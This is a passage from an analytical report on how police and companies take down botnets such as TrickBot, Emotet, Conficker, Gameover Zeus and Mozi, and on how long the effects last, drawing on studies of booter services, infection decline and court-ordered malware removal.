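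Seizing domain names takes fewer legal orders than seizing servers. One company keeps the master list of names for each ending, such as .com, and it can redirect a name no matter where the server is. Many criminals also buy their names from the same few sellers.

Police then try to seize everything on the same day. If they took the servers one at a time, the operators could use the remaining ones to send infected machines a new list of addresses.

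After seizing the domain names, defenders point them at a sinkhole, a server they control, so that infected machines no longer reach the criminals. If the malware contacts an IP address instead of a domain name, police must either have the hosting company redirect the traffic or take over the server themselves. These methods are not enough against botnets built to survive the loss of their servers.

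Preparing a takedown takes far longer than carrying it out. German investigators began work on Emotet in August 2018 and acted against it on 26 January 2021, almost two and a half years later. DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) describes a two-year investigation across eight countries. During the TrickBot operation, Microsoft could find a new command server, identify its host, choose a legal method and get the server disabled in under three hours. One host acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft.

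Those hours were possible only because Microsoft already had the map, an open court case and contacts at hosting companies around the world.

### TrickBot, October 2020

TrickBot appeared in 2016 as software for stealing bank details. By 2020 it had infected more than a million computers, and criminals used it to deliver ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Microsoft and its partners wanted to disrupt TrickBot before the American election on 3 November. US Cyber Command, a military hacking unit, had already corrupted settings on the botnet's command servers in September, according to IBM's *Trickbot rising*.

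Microsoft identified 69 core servers and had 62 disabled. The other seven were infected household devices. The operators then tried to add 59 new servers, and Microsoft's partners disabled all but one. By 18 October, six days after the public announcement, 120 of the 128 known servers (94%) were down.

That figure is high, but it covers only the servers Microsoft knew about and doesn't measure how many infected computers had lost contact with the operators. In little more than a week, the operators had also tried to replace almost as many servers as they had lost. CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* reports early doubts about whether the operation was working, and TechTarget's *Microsoft* mentions researchers who had already seen TrickBot active again.

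TrickBot had clearly recovered by late November 2020. Arsene and Tudorica (2020), in *TrickBot is Dead. Long Live TrickBot!*, found new versions of the software with updated communications and a new set of command servers that relied on MikroTik routers. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims in 149 countries over roughly the next eleven months. Check Point ranked TrickBot the most common malware in May, June and September 2021.

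TrickBot's operators seem to have retired it themselves. Intel 471's *Something strange is going on with Trickbot* suggests they moved to other software, including Emotet, because TrickBot was old and security products recognised it easily.

The operation looks better when judged by its stated aim of hampering the botnet until the election. Microsoft reported on 20 October that the operators were mainly setting up servers instead of launching new attacks, and had turned to a rival group for help with distribution. A few weeks' interruption may have been worth the effort, but it did not end the botnet.

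### Emotet, January 2021

Emotet usually arrived in an e-mail with a malicious Word document. Its operators then sold access to the infected computers to other criminals, who installed their own programs, including TrickBot. Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021) reports that 1.6 million computers were infected at some point between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, though not necessarily all at the same time. About 45,000 of them were in the United States.

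Police took over the Emotet botnet from inside instead of just switching off its servers. They captured 700 or more servers, according to Paganini's *Operation Reacharound* (2021). Foreign police working with the FBI had gained access to a server that distributed Emotet's updates. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that police used this access to send infected machines a file that cut them off from the botnet but left any other malicious software in place.

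German police used the same channel to send infected machines a module that removed Emotet three months later, on 25 April, as HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* reports. Police had also arrested two people. The operation was much more thorough than the one against TrickBot because it removed the control servers and then the software on victims' machines.

The takedown kept Emotet away for almost ten months. Duncan (2021) writes in *Emotet Returns* that leftover parts of the network sent some e-mails in the first few weeks, and that nothing new appeared until 15 November. Intel 471 dates the return to the day before, when TrickBot's command servers sent infected machines a command to download Emotet. Emotet had previously installed TrickBot, as HKCERT notes, so the two botnets had swapped roles.

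The incomplete takedown of TrickBot in 2020 helped to undo the more complete takedown of Emotet. Emotet's operators didn't need to find a million new victims by e-mail, because they could use TrickBot's existing access to many computers.

Early measurements of the revived botnet differ. The tracking project abuse.ch, quoted by CISO MAG, counted a rise in Emotet's active command servers from 8 to 14 in a day. Cisco Talos judged the first e-mail campaigns smaller than those at Emotet's peak. Ladutska and colleagues estimated that Emotet's activity from November was at least 50% of the January level and was still rising in December. The new version used a different encryption method, so the operators had been able to develop the program further.

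### Operation Endgame, 2024 to 2026

Operation Endgame is an ongoing European and North American campaign that attacks several botnets and their suppliers at once. Many of its targets are loaders, programs like Emotet that infect a computer and then install other criminals' software on it. Disabling several together makes it harder for one to revive another or for customers to switch to one that still works.

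| Phase | Main targets | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Bumblebee, Smokeloader, Pikabot, TrickBot | More than 100 | 1,300 |
| May 2025 | DanaBot, Qakbot, Bumblebee, TrickBot and three others | About 300 | About 650 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 |

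The German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Worldwide investigation against cyber crime crowned by success* (2024) dates the first phase of Operation Endgame to 28 and 29 May 2024 and names seven participating countries. Heise's *Operation Endgame* gives the seizure figures and links the six programs to at least 15 ransomware groups. Police obtained ten arrest warrants but made only four arrests, according to it-daily's *BKA*.

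Euro Security's *BKA* (2025) reports that investigators identified 37 suspects and obtained 20 international arrest warrants in the second phase. Europol, the EU's police agency, said this phase partly targeted variants and successor groups that had emerged since the first. Both phases targeted Bumblebee and TrickBot.

The June 2026 phase lasted two weeks. Albanian Daily News' *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (2026) reports that investigators flagged cryptocurrency worth €41 million so that its holders could not use it. They also recovered 27 million stolen login credentials (Fadilpašić, 2026).

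Police in nine countries carried out the latest phase, which Europol announced on 12 November 2026. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) attributes 120 of the seized servers to CastleRAT, which gives attackers remote control of a computer. It attributes only 14 servers but 218 domains to Gootloader, and reports that police also cleaned 681 hacked websites that were spreading Gootloader. The Dutch police write in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026) that Gootloader had long escaped them because its developers kept changing how it worked.

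The remaining servers, about 100, belonged to StealC, a password-stealing program that police had already targeted in June. Otto doesn't say whether the operators had set these servers up since then or investigators had missed them the first time. Either way, StealC had a substantial network five months after the June seizure.

Endgame as a whole is hard to judge from these numbers. They record how much police seized, so a botnet with more servers produces a larger total. Nobody has published a measurement of the resulting fall in ransomware attacks comparable to the studies of attack-for-hire websites described below.

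### Lumma Stealer and DanaBot

Lumma Stealer and DanaBot both lost their infrastructure in the same week of May 2025. Lumma Stealer was a password-stealing program that its developers rented out by subscription. Microsoft had found it on about 394,000 Windows computers over the previous two months. In an operation separate from Endgame, Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 domains, and American authorities took over the control panels that customers used.

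Lumma's developer told customers that police could not seize the main server because of its location, but had broken into it and erased it. The service resumed within weeks. By July it was attacking about as many targets as before, using new hosting companies and relying less on providers that cooperate with police.

Lumma declined more sharply in the autumn, apparently without police involvement. Unknown people published the names and personal details of its alleged operators and took over its Telegram accounts. Many customers then moved to competitors, including StealC.

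American prosecutors charged 16 people over DanaBot, which they said had infected more than 300,000 computers and caused at least $50 million in damage. Most of the defendants were in Russia, out of the prosecutors' reach. DanaBot stayed largely inactive for about six months, until the security company Zscaler found a new version with new command servers in November 2025.

DanaBot's operators stayed away for longer than Lumma's, which one might not expect from the number of servers seized. DanaBot's operators faced public charges, but they also ran a smaller business, so the charges may not be the reason.

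### Measuring the effect on attack-for-hire websites

The best evidence about seizures concerns booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for around $10 to $20 a month. Typical customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Many booters use other people's badly configured servers rather than a botnet. The operator sends such a server a small request with the victim's address forged as the return address, and the server sends a much larger reply to the victim.

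These attacks are unusually easy to count because researchers can run decoys that look like badly configured servers. When an operator tries to use one in an attack, the decoy records the victim's address without passing on the flood of traffic.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), used five years of decoy records together with the running totals that booters display on their own websites. They modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 with negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. In simplified form, the model is:

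ln(expected attacks) = constant + trend × week + seasonal terms + effect × takedown

The variable "Takedown" is 1 in the weeks when the effect of a seizure seems to last and 0 in all others. The model therefore compares the number of attacks after a seizure with the number expected from the trend and season, not just with the number in the week before.

In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. Attacks fell to an estimated level roughly a third below what was expected (95% confidence interval: 27% to 37%), and the reduction lasted ten weeks. Attacks on American targets fell by 49%, while the change in France was not statistically significant.

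Police had less effect with a narrower operation in April 2018, when they seized Webstresser, the largest booter of its time. Attacks fell by 21% two weeks later but recovered three weeks after that. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

Closing a marketplace reduced attacks for longer than either seizure did. In October 2016, the hacking website HackForums shut the section where booters advertised, after a call between its owner and an FBI agent. Attacks were 30% lower for 13 weeks. The closure made booters harder for customers to find but didn't disable any of them.

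Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks dropped below the model's prediction, then matched them to known events. Choosing the periods after seeing the data makes an effect look more certain than it is, and something else could have caused a drop. The differences between countries are some evidence that the events did matter. Webstresser's closure had clear effects in the United States and much of Europe but not in Russia, where its customers had less reason to fear arrest.

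*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the December 2018 seizures using traffic from a major Internet exchange and two providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter soon resumed under a new domain. Collier and colleagues say the study found a smaller drop than they did, possibly because it covered too short a period to account for seasonal variation.

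#### The larger seizures of 2022 and 2023

Four years later police tried again on a larger scale. On 14 December 2022 they seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating, and on 5 May 2023 they seized 13 more. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues helped the police choose targets and then measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). They hosted the warning page that replaced the seized websites, so they could see who still tried to visit.

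Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters affected in May came back, after a median of 42 hours. Nine of these had already lost a domain in December, and their operators had become quicker at bringing a new domain into use. The second time, the median booter was online an hour after its operator registered the new domain.

The study used four sets of attack data covering two years. The last column of the table gives the December effect in each model as a percentage.

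| Data | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Modelled fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, attacks of the type booters favour | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

All four falls are statistically significant, but some of the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Hopscotch runs from 3% to 62%. Attacks returned to their earlier level within about six weeks. The May seizures had no significant effect in any of the four.

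Christmas makes the December result harder to interpret. Around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, the same models show falls of 37% in the Hopscotch data and 18% in the Netscout data, about as large as those after the seizures. The other two sources show no significant fall that Christmas, which is the best reason to think that the seizures themselves had some effect. Vu and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper limit.

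Both rounds of seizures also missed two booters that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks. The websites that came back attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, but the number of attacks recovered, probably because new booters opened or customers found other services and methods.

### No-IP and its customers

The clearest case of harm to bystanders happened in 2014, when Microsoft took control of domains belonging to No-IP, a legitimate Nevada company that runs a dynamic domain name service. Many home internet connections get a new IP address from time to time, and the service gives them a fixed name that always leads to the current one. People use these names to reach security cameras, game servers and office computers. Criminals also use them so that infected machines can still reach a command server after it moves.

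Microsoft wanted to stop two families of malicious software that used about 18,000 No-IP names. A federal court in Nevada granted it control of more than 20 of No-IP's most popular domains without first hearing from the company, and Microsoft took them over on 30 June. It planned to block the malicious names and answer lookups for all the others as usual.

Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the volume of lookups, and legitimate names stopped working too. No-IP said the failure affected about four million names and 1.8 million customers. If those figures are right, the failure disrupted more than 200 names for every one Microsoft had meant to block. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said it had fixed the problem within a day, but No-IP's customers kept reporting failures. No-IP had its domains back by 3 July.

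The two companies settled within days. Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly supported the criminals and said it regretted the disruption.

Secrecy, which makes simultaneous seizure possible, contributed to the damage. Microsoft argued that any warning would let the criminals move, a reasonable concern in most takedowns. But No-IP said it would have blocked the names if Microsoft had asked, and it knew how many lookups its service received. Seizing a domain registered by one criminal affects hardly anyone else, but when millions of users share the domain, its new owner must run a working service from the first minute.

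In the TrickBot operation, police could have caused similar harm by cutting off every infected router that served as a command server. Microsoft left those routers to Internet providers, which tried to clean them while keeping customers connected. This reduced the harm, but it also meant that seven of the original command servers were still not disabled on 18 October.

### Why some takedowns last longer

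Collier and colleagues say that arrests should matter because they stop the same person from starting again the next day, but they leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to be effective. In their data, publicity about trials and sentences had no consistent effect on the number of attacks.

Arrests have not reliably stopped botnets. Emotet returned despite two arrests, and TrickBot's group kept working after one of its developers was arrested in February 2021. TrickBot itself had appeared after Russian authorities arrested the operators of an earlier program, Dyre, and it used much of the same code. The arrests ended Dyre, but someone who had its code or knew it well was evidently still free.

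Most of the arrests in these cases also caught only some of a group's members. A botnet can survive the loss of a developer or an administrator if others know how to run it. Warrants against people in countries that won't extradite them may restrict their travel and make their business partners nervous, but don't stop them from renting servers.

Fear of arrest may have closed more booters than the arrests themselves. After the booter seizures of December 2022, 23 booters never came back, although police had arrested only seven people. One operator told customers that the income was too risky to rely on and that more police action was coming. But the operators who left may have been those who earned least.

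Seizing servers doesn't normally deprive the operators of their source code, because they can keep copies anywhere. Emotet's operators must have kept or recovered theirs, and DanaBot's released a new version. Code can also remain available to others after its author loses interest in it. The author of Mirai, a program for building botnets out of household devices, published the code in 2016, apparently because he feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having it. Others could then build their own Mirai botnets. One former booter operator put his code up for sale three months after the seizures.

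Losing customers' trust seems to do a booter more lasting damage than losing its domain. Its operators can copy the website to a new domain in an hour, but customers have to find the new address and decide whether it's safe. Britain's National Crime Agency tried to make customers doubt that booter sites were safe by running fake ones that collected registrations and then displayed a warning. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months. Vu and colleagues also found that forum users took the risk of arrest more seriously than they had five years earlier, although the number of relevant posts was small.

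Lumma's customers came back after police seized its domains, but many left after strangers exposed the people behind it and took over the accounts they used to reach customers. In 2025, as part of Operation Endgame, police in several countries used a customer database seized the year before to detain or question people who had bought access to computers infected with Smokeloader.

Customers can also help revive a botnet. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who think Conti ransomware's operators played a large part in Emotet's return. The Conti group needed a steady supply of infected computers and wanted its old supplier back. As long as that demand remains, criminals have a reason to rebuild or replace the botnets that police take down.

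### The case for repeated takedowns

Supporters of takedowns don't usually promise a permanent shutdown. Microsoft argued that TrickBot's operators would have to spend time setting up new servers and connecting them to the infected machines, which would leave them less time for attacks. The company went back to court for further orders as new servers appeared. The planners of Operation Endgame have also carried out repeated takedowns over several years.

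Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, by the same researchers as the 2025 booter study, makes the argument more generally. It says the market should never feel stable again, and that it would be a success if booters became a niche service for committed criminals instead of an easy tool for teenagers. An advertising campaign by the National Crime Agency offers some support. From December 2017 to June 2018, people in Britain who searched for booters saw an advert warning that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those months, while attacks on American targets kept rising.

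Police can also take the operators' money, which can be much harder to replace than a domain name. When they disrupted the Qakbot botnet in 2023, they seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

The evidence that repeated seizures weaken booter operators is mixed. The second round of seizures came less than five months after the first, but every booter came back and attacks didn't measurably fall. If the harm to operators simply accumulated, the second round should have been more damaging than the first. Operators had learned to keep spare domains ready, and the share of seized domains with an American registrar had fallen from 88% to 69%. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first round may have driven out the less committed operators, leaving only the persistent ones for the second.

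Seizing a booter's domain also takes more work than replacing it. For each round, investigators must gather evidence and obtain orders in several countries, while the operator can register a new domain and be back online in perhaps an afternoon. Large botnets are harder to rebuild, since Emotet's operators took ten months and used another gang's network to do it. Repeated seizures therefore seem most useful against services that are slow to rebuild, or when even a few weeks of disruption are valuable, as they were before the 2020 election.

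## Botnets without a fixed control server, and the machines left infected

The takedowns of TrickBot and Emotet depended on finding servers that the botnets could not work without. Some botnets avoid that weakness. Their infected machines compute new domain names every day, pass orders to one another, or look up the current command server on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across thousands of computers. Defenders have silenced botnets of all these kinds, at least for a while. But most of the machines stayed infected, and their owners were slow to clean or replace them.

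### Conficker's daily domain names

The Conficker worm, whose packets kept leaving Egypt during the 2011 shutdown, first appeared in November 2008. It spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier. Each day, infected machines computed a new list of 250 meaningless domain names, the same on every machine, and tried to contact them. The worm's author could run the same calculation, register one of the names and leave new instructions there. Seizing that name would achieve little, because the next day's list was different.

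Researchers soon worked out the calculation from the worm's code, so they could predict the names and register them first. But they had to hold every name on the list, because the author needed only one to reach the infected machines. Conficker accepted only updates with the author's digital signature, which nobody can produce without the author's secret key. Researchers who registered a name could therefore count the machines that connected to it and keep the author from using it, but they couldn't order the machines to delete the worm.

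The cost of registering domain names soon became a problem. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a history written for ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, reports that one small company was registering 500 names a day at its own expense. CircleID (2009) puts the cost at thousands of dollars a day for the foreseeable future. The security company FireEye had recently used this method against Srizbi, a spam botnet, but ran out of money after about two weeks, and the criminals regained control.

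In February 2009, ICANN agreed to waive its fees, and the companies that manage .com, .org and other endings themselves began to block Conficker's domain names. They formed the Conficker Working Group with Microsoft, antivirus companies and academics. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it had already secured every Conficker name for the next ten days.

The worm's author responded within weeks. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), the new version would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 domain endings from 1 April, up from 250 names across eight. Most of the added endings belonged to individual countries. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 members, says the group had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 national registries to cooperate.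 Some refused to block names without a court order, which was a serious obstacle because the list changed daily.

The longer list also made it harder for the author to reach the machines, because each one tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names. If the author registered *n* names, the share of machines that would try at least one of them that day is roughly:

1 − 0.99^*n*

One name would reach 1% of the machines and 69 would reach half, whereas in the earlier versions a single name could reach all of them. Some members of the working group suspected that the long list was meant mainly to exhaust the group.

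Blocking the names took a lot of work. By late March 2009, a single registry operator, Afilias, had blocked more than 300,000 names and expected to pass a million within the year, according to InternetNews.com's *Conficker*. Many members of the group worked nights and weekends alongside full-time jobs. They also had to check names that already belonged to somebody. One name on the list for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, whose website might have collapsed under millions of requests from infected machines. The airline redirected the name to one of the group's sinkholes. The group occasionally shut down legitimate websites by mistake but seems to have restored them quickly.

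On at least two days, 10 and 17 March, the group overlooked a name it should have registered, and the author used the openings to move more machines to the new version. In all, nearly a million machines changed over.

On 1 April the group blocked every name and nothing happened. About a week later, the author updated the machines anyway, through a peer-to-peer channel that the new version also contained. The update installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake software for $50 to $100.

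The working group did keep the author away from most of the older infections, which numbered several million and had no such channel. Members interviewed by the Rendon Group called this their biggest success. How much the blocking contributed is unclear, because publicity and a $250,000 reward may also have deterred the author. Piscitello concludes that blocking domain names doesn't scale, since an author can lengthen the list far more easily than defenders can recruit another hundred registries.

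### Gameover Zeus and its peer lists

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a peer list with the addresses of some other infected machines. It regularly contacts those machines to exchange orders and more addresses.

Gameover Zeus, which stole banking passwords, was one of the most damaging botnets without a fixed control server. Its predecessors used central servers, which defenders had learned to track and block. According to *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here* (Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues, 2013), the peer-to-peer version appeared in September 2011, apparently in response to those efforts.

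Even measuring such a botnet is difficult. In 2013, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, in *SoK*, estimated the size of all eleven peer-to-peer botnets then active and found that some families had more than a million machines. They used crawlers and sensors. A crawler asks a known machine for its list of peers, then asks each of those peers for theirs, and so on. A sensor joins the botnet and waits for other machines to contact it.

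The crawler and sensor counts could differ by a factor of about 100. Between 60% and 87% of the machines that the crawlers listed were behind home routers, firewalls or proxies, so the crawlers couldn't contact them to check that they were real. Sensors can detect many of these machines because a machine behind a home router can still open connections to others.

Estimates for Gameover Zeus also vary. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) cites a peak of about 200,000 machines, whereas the US Justice Department estimated 500,000 to a million in 2014.

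Rossow and colleagues explain that peer-to-peer botnets are vulnerable because their machines have to accept addresses from other machines whose identity they can't check. Checking would require a central authority. A defender can therefore join the botnet and offer the addresses of sinkholes as ordinary peers. If these replace all the genuine entries in a machine's list, the machine communicates only with the defender's sinkholes. Researchers used this method, known as peer-list poisoning, against two versions of the Kelihos botnet in September 2011 and March 2012, but a third version was still running late in 2012.

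Gameover Zeus's peer lists were harder to poison. A sinkhole has to contact infected machines often to replace their entries quickly, and these machines automatically blocked any peer that contacted them too often. A machine that lost touch with its peers could also fall back on generated domain names, as Conficker did, and get a fresh peer list there. Poisoning the lists alone would therefore have worked only until the operators registered one of those names.

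*Reliable Recon in Adversarial Peer-to-Peer Botnets*, by Andriesse, Rossow and Bos, recounts that the botnet survived several attempts before researchers and police crippled it in May 2014. This time they attacked both channels at once. Security companies and university researchers fed false entries into the peer lists, while an American court ordered registries to keep the operators from obtaining the generated names. The Justice Department reported in July that nearly all the infected machines were still under the defenders' control and that infections had fallen by 31%.

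That same month, criminals began distributing a new version that had no peer-to-peer network and relied on generated names alone. They had to start infecting machines again, so the operation had taken away most of their existing network. Asghari and colleagues nevertheless describe the episode as a tug of war rather than a definitive takedown.

A national filter can also separate the members of a peer-to-peer botnet. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) tracked Hajime, which infects household devices, and found that almost all its Iranian machines became unreachable at the same time in the autumn of 2022. According to the study, the likely cause was censorship during the Mahsa Amini protests. But its crawlers measured from abroad, so machines inside Iran may still have been able to reach one another.

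### Mozi's kill switch

Conficker and many later botnets accepted only updates signed by their operators, so defenders could not use a botnet's own channel to remove it. Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of home routers and video recorders that appeared in 2019, is a rare case in which someone did send a removal command. Its activity collapsed in August 2023, first in India and then in China. The security company ESET later traced the collapse to an update that stopped the malicious program and replaced it with a harmless one.

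The update carried a valid signature and shared code with the original program, so its sender probably had both the secret key and the source code. ESET suggested that the sender was either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced the creators to cooperate, but nobody has publicly established which.

Mohammed and colleagues found that Mozi was still spreading two years after the kill switch, which many people had described as a complete takedown. They monitored unused addresses to detect machines trying to infect others, and collected peer lists from the network. They identified an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025. Earlier studies had found around 17,000 in 2022 and 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019. The studies used different methods, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

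Mozi persists because infected devices host copies of the program and keep scanning for new victims. Half of the infections lasted less than about ten hours, so new ones must have constantly replaced them. The network also has a stable core of just 83 machines that remained active throughout the measurements and appeared at some point in the peer lists of 71% of the others. Mohammed and colleagues suggest that removing such machines could seriously weaken the network.

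Nobody seems to be running Mozi any more. Mohammed and colleagues found no new versions or instructions, and the newest flaw it exploits dates from 2022. But infected machines still follow the original instructions and contact a web address that is registered but offline, so the researchers think Mozi's creators could revive it.

### Command addresses on a blockchain

Glupteba, a botnet of about a million Windows computers, used the Bitcoin blockchain as a backup way to find its command servers. If a machine couldn't reach its server, it searched the blockchain for payments from particular Bitcoin accounts. The operators had attached an encrypted domain name to these payments, which the machine decrypted to find the new server. No company or court can delete a Bitcoin payment once the network has recorded it.

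In December 2021, Google worked with hosting companies to disable Glupteba's servers, closed the operators' accounts and sued two Russians it accused of running the botnet. Google later reported that the number of infected machines had fallen by 78%. But the security company Nozomi Networks found a new campaign that had started in June 2022. The operators were using ten times as many servers hidden behind Tor as before. Tor is a network that conceals a server's location. Nozomi could trace their activity partly because the Bitcoin ledger is public.

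Kimwolf, one of the botnets in the Justice Department's March 2026 operation, uses a more direct version of the same idea. It mainly infects Android TV boxes. The research group XLab estimated that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. XLab had taken over one of the botnet's control domains and saw about 2.7 million IP addresses contact it in three days.

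Network operators and security companies repeatedly blocked Kimwolf's command servers in late 2025. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a new version of the malware on 3 February 2026 and says its developers designed it in response to the December takedowns. The new version looks up its command servers in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory on the Ethereum blockchain. If that fails, it tries a server hidden behind Tor.

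CyberScoop explains that police can't seize a name in the Ethereum directory the way they can seize an ordinary domain name, because no registration company controls the record.

The design still depends on things that defenders can block. Infected TV boxes don't hold a copy of the ledger, so they look up the name through one of five public gateways whose addresses are in the program. A gateway could refuse to answer for that name, or an Internet provider could block the gateway, though blocking it might also affect legitimate users. The directory leads to an ordinary server, which a hosting company can disconnect, although the blockchain lets the operators replace it quickly. Anyone can read the ledger, so defenders can learn a new address as soon as the bots do.

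The Kimwolf operators' search for backup ways to control the botnet has also affected outside services. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that they experimented with I2P, another anonymity network, and that a researcher who tracks them thought any harm to I2P was unintended. Late in 2025, the botnet sent so many DNS lookups through Cloudflare's public service that its control domains repeatedly displaced Amazon, Apple and Google in Cloudflare's ranking of popular sites.

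Two months after the March seizure, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man from Ottawa on suspicion of running the botnet. The new version of the botnet had been running since February, before the seizure. It shows that the operators had prepared for a takedown, but it is only weak evidence that the botnet recovered from one, although *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) presented it as a rebirth in August.

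### How slowly infected machines disappear

Conficker is the best case for measuring how fast the number of infected machines falls without further intervention, because its operators abandoned it and defenders kept recording connections from infected machines. Asghari and colleagues analysed these records for 62 countries, covering February 2009 to September 2014.

An infected machine can appear under many addresses over time. German home connections typically got a new address every day, while Dutch ones could keep the same address for months, so a weekly count would have exaggerated the number of German infections. The researchers therefore counted the distinct addresses seen in each hour and averaged them. This misses machines that are switched off but still allows a fair comparison of rates of decline. They also removed sudden drops caused by faults in the sinkholes and divided each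 country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

In each country, infections grew, levelled off and then declined. The model uses one formula before the peak and another after it:

before the peak: *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

after the peak: *H* × e^(−*γ*(*t* − *t*ₚ))

Here *t* is the time in weeks, *K* is the level at which growth would stop, *r* is the growth rate and *t*₀ is the midpoint of the growth. *H* is the height of the peak, *t*ₚ is its date and *γ* is the rate of decline. The median *γ* was 0.009 a week, so infections fell by 37% a year. At that rate, the number of infected machines halves in about a year and a half and falls by 90% in nearly five years. Infections fell by about 23% a year in the slower countries and by more than half in the fastest.

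Infections peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after defenders took over the domain names. Cutting the operators off did not stop the worm from copying itself to new machines. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* reports more than 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the worm appeared.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to speed up the cleaning. These typically collected the addresses of infected machines, passed them to Internet providers and offered the owners free removal tools. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections declined faster in these countries than in others. A test comparing the two groups' rates of decline gave a *p*-value of 0.54, so a difference as large as the observed one could easily have arisen by chance. But only a handful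 of countries had such centres, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

Most infected machines were on the networks of ordinary Internet providers, so the centres were not simply focusing on the wrong networks. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data on to providers. The providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous and helping customers costs money. Two North American providers that did warn their customers said some repeatedly ignored the warnings and others were soon reinfected.

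The owners also seem to have been unusually hard to reach. In many countries, Conficker infections declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so people with infected machines were less likely than average to replace them. Differences between countries in unlicensed software use and general technological development explained 78% of the variation in peak infections, after allowing for how many people used the vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates. Asghari and colleagues therefore favour updates and removal tools that run automatically.

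Leaving the machines infected was still a risk, even with the operators gone, because a machine open to one infection is often open to others. About 15% of the IP addresses in the Gameover Zeus sinkhole also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole. Addresses shared between machines probably inflate that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still found a 6% overlap.

Conficker declined because newer versions of Windows were immune to it, but botnets of household devices may persist because people keep connecting vulnerable devices. In September 2025, the number of Mozi infections on one Pakistani provider's network jumped from 4 to 1,014, perhaps because old devices had come into use there. Some devices are sold with malware already installed. Krebs on Security reports that in November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million such TV boxes.

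### Removing malware by court order

Police can also remove malicious software themselves, as they did with Emotet's uninstaller. In the United States this normally requires a search warrant, because agents are entering computers that belong to victims. A federal judge can usually authorise searches only within one district, but since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed a single warrant to cover hacked computers in five or more districts. The FBI must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, which it often does through their Internet providers.

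The FBI used such warrants against PlugX, a spying program that the Justice Department attributes to hackers working for the Chinese government. One version spread through USB drives and contacted a single fixed IP address. Its operators had stopped using that address, and in September 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired it for $7. Some 90,000 to 100,000 other IP addresses contacted it every day.

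This version of PlugX accepted commands without verifying who sent them, and it had a built-in command to delete itself. French police and Sekoia began using that command in July 2024. The FBI tested it and then obtained nine warrants, the first in August. When the last one expired in January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from 4,258 computers and networks in the United States.

That is a small part of the worldwide total. American warrants didn't cover machines abroad, so other countries had to decide whether their own laws allowed a foreign company or their police to send the command. Machines without an Internet connection never received the command. It also didn't remove the copies of PlugX on USB drives, which could reinfect a clean computer.

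Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, hid its attacks on American infrastructure behind a botnet of home and small-office routers, mostly old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. In December 2023, under warrants from a court in Texas, the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of these routers and changed their settings to block contact with the rest of the botnet.

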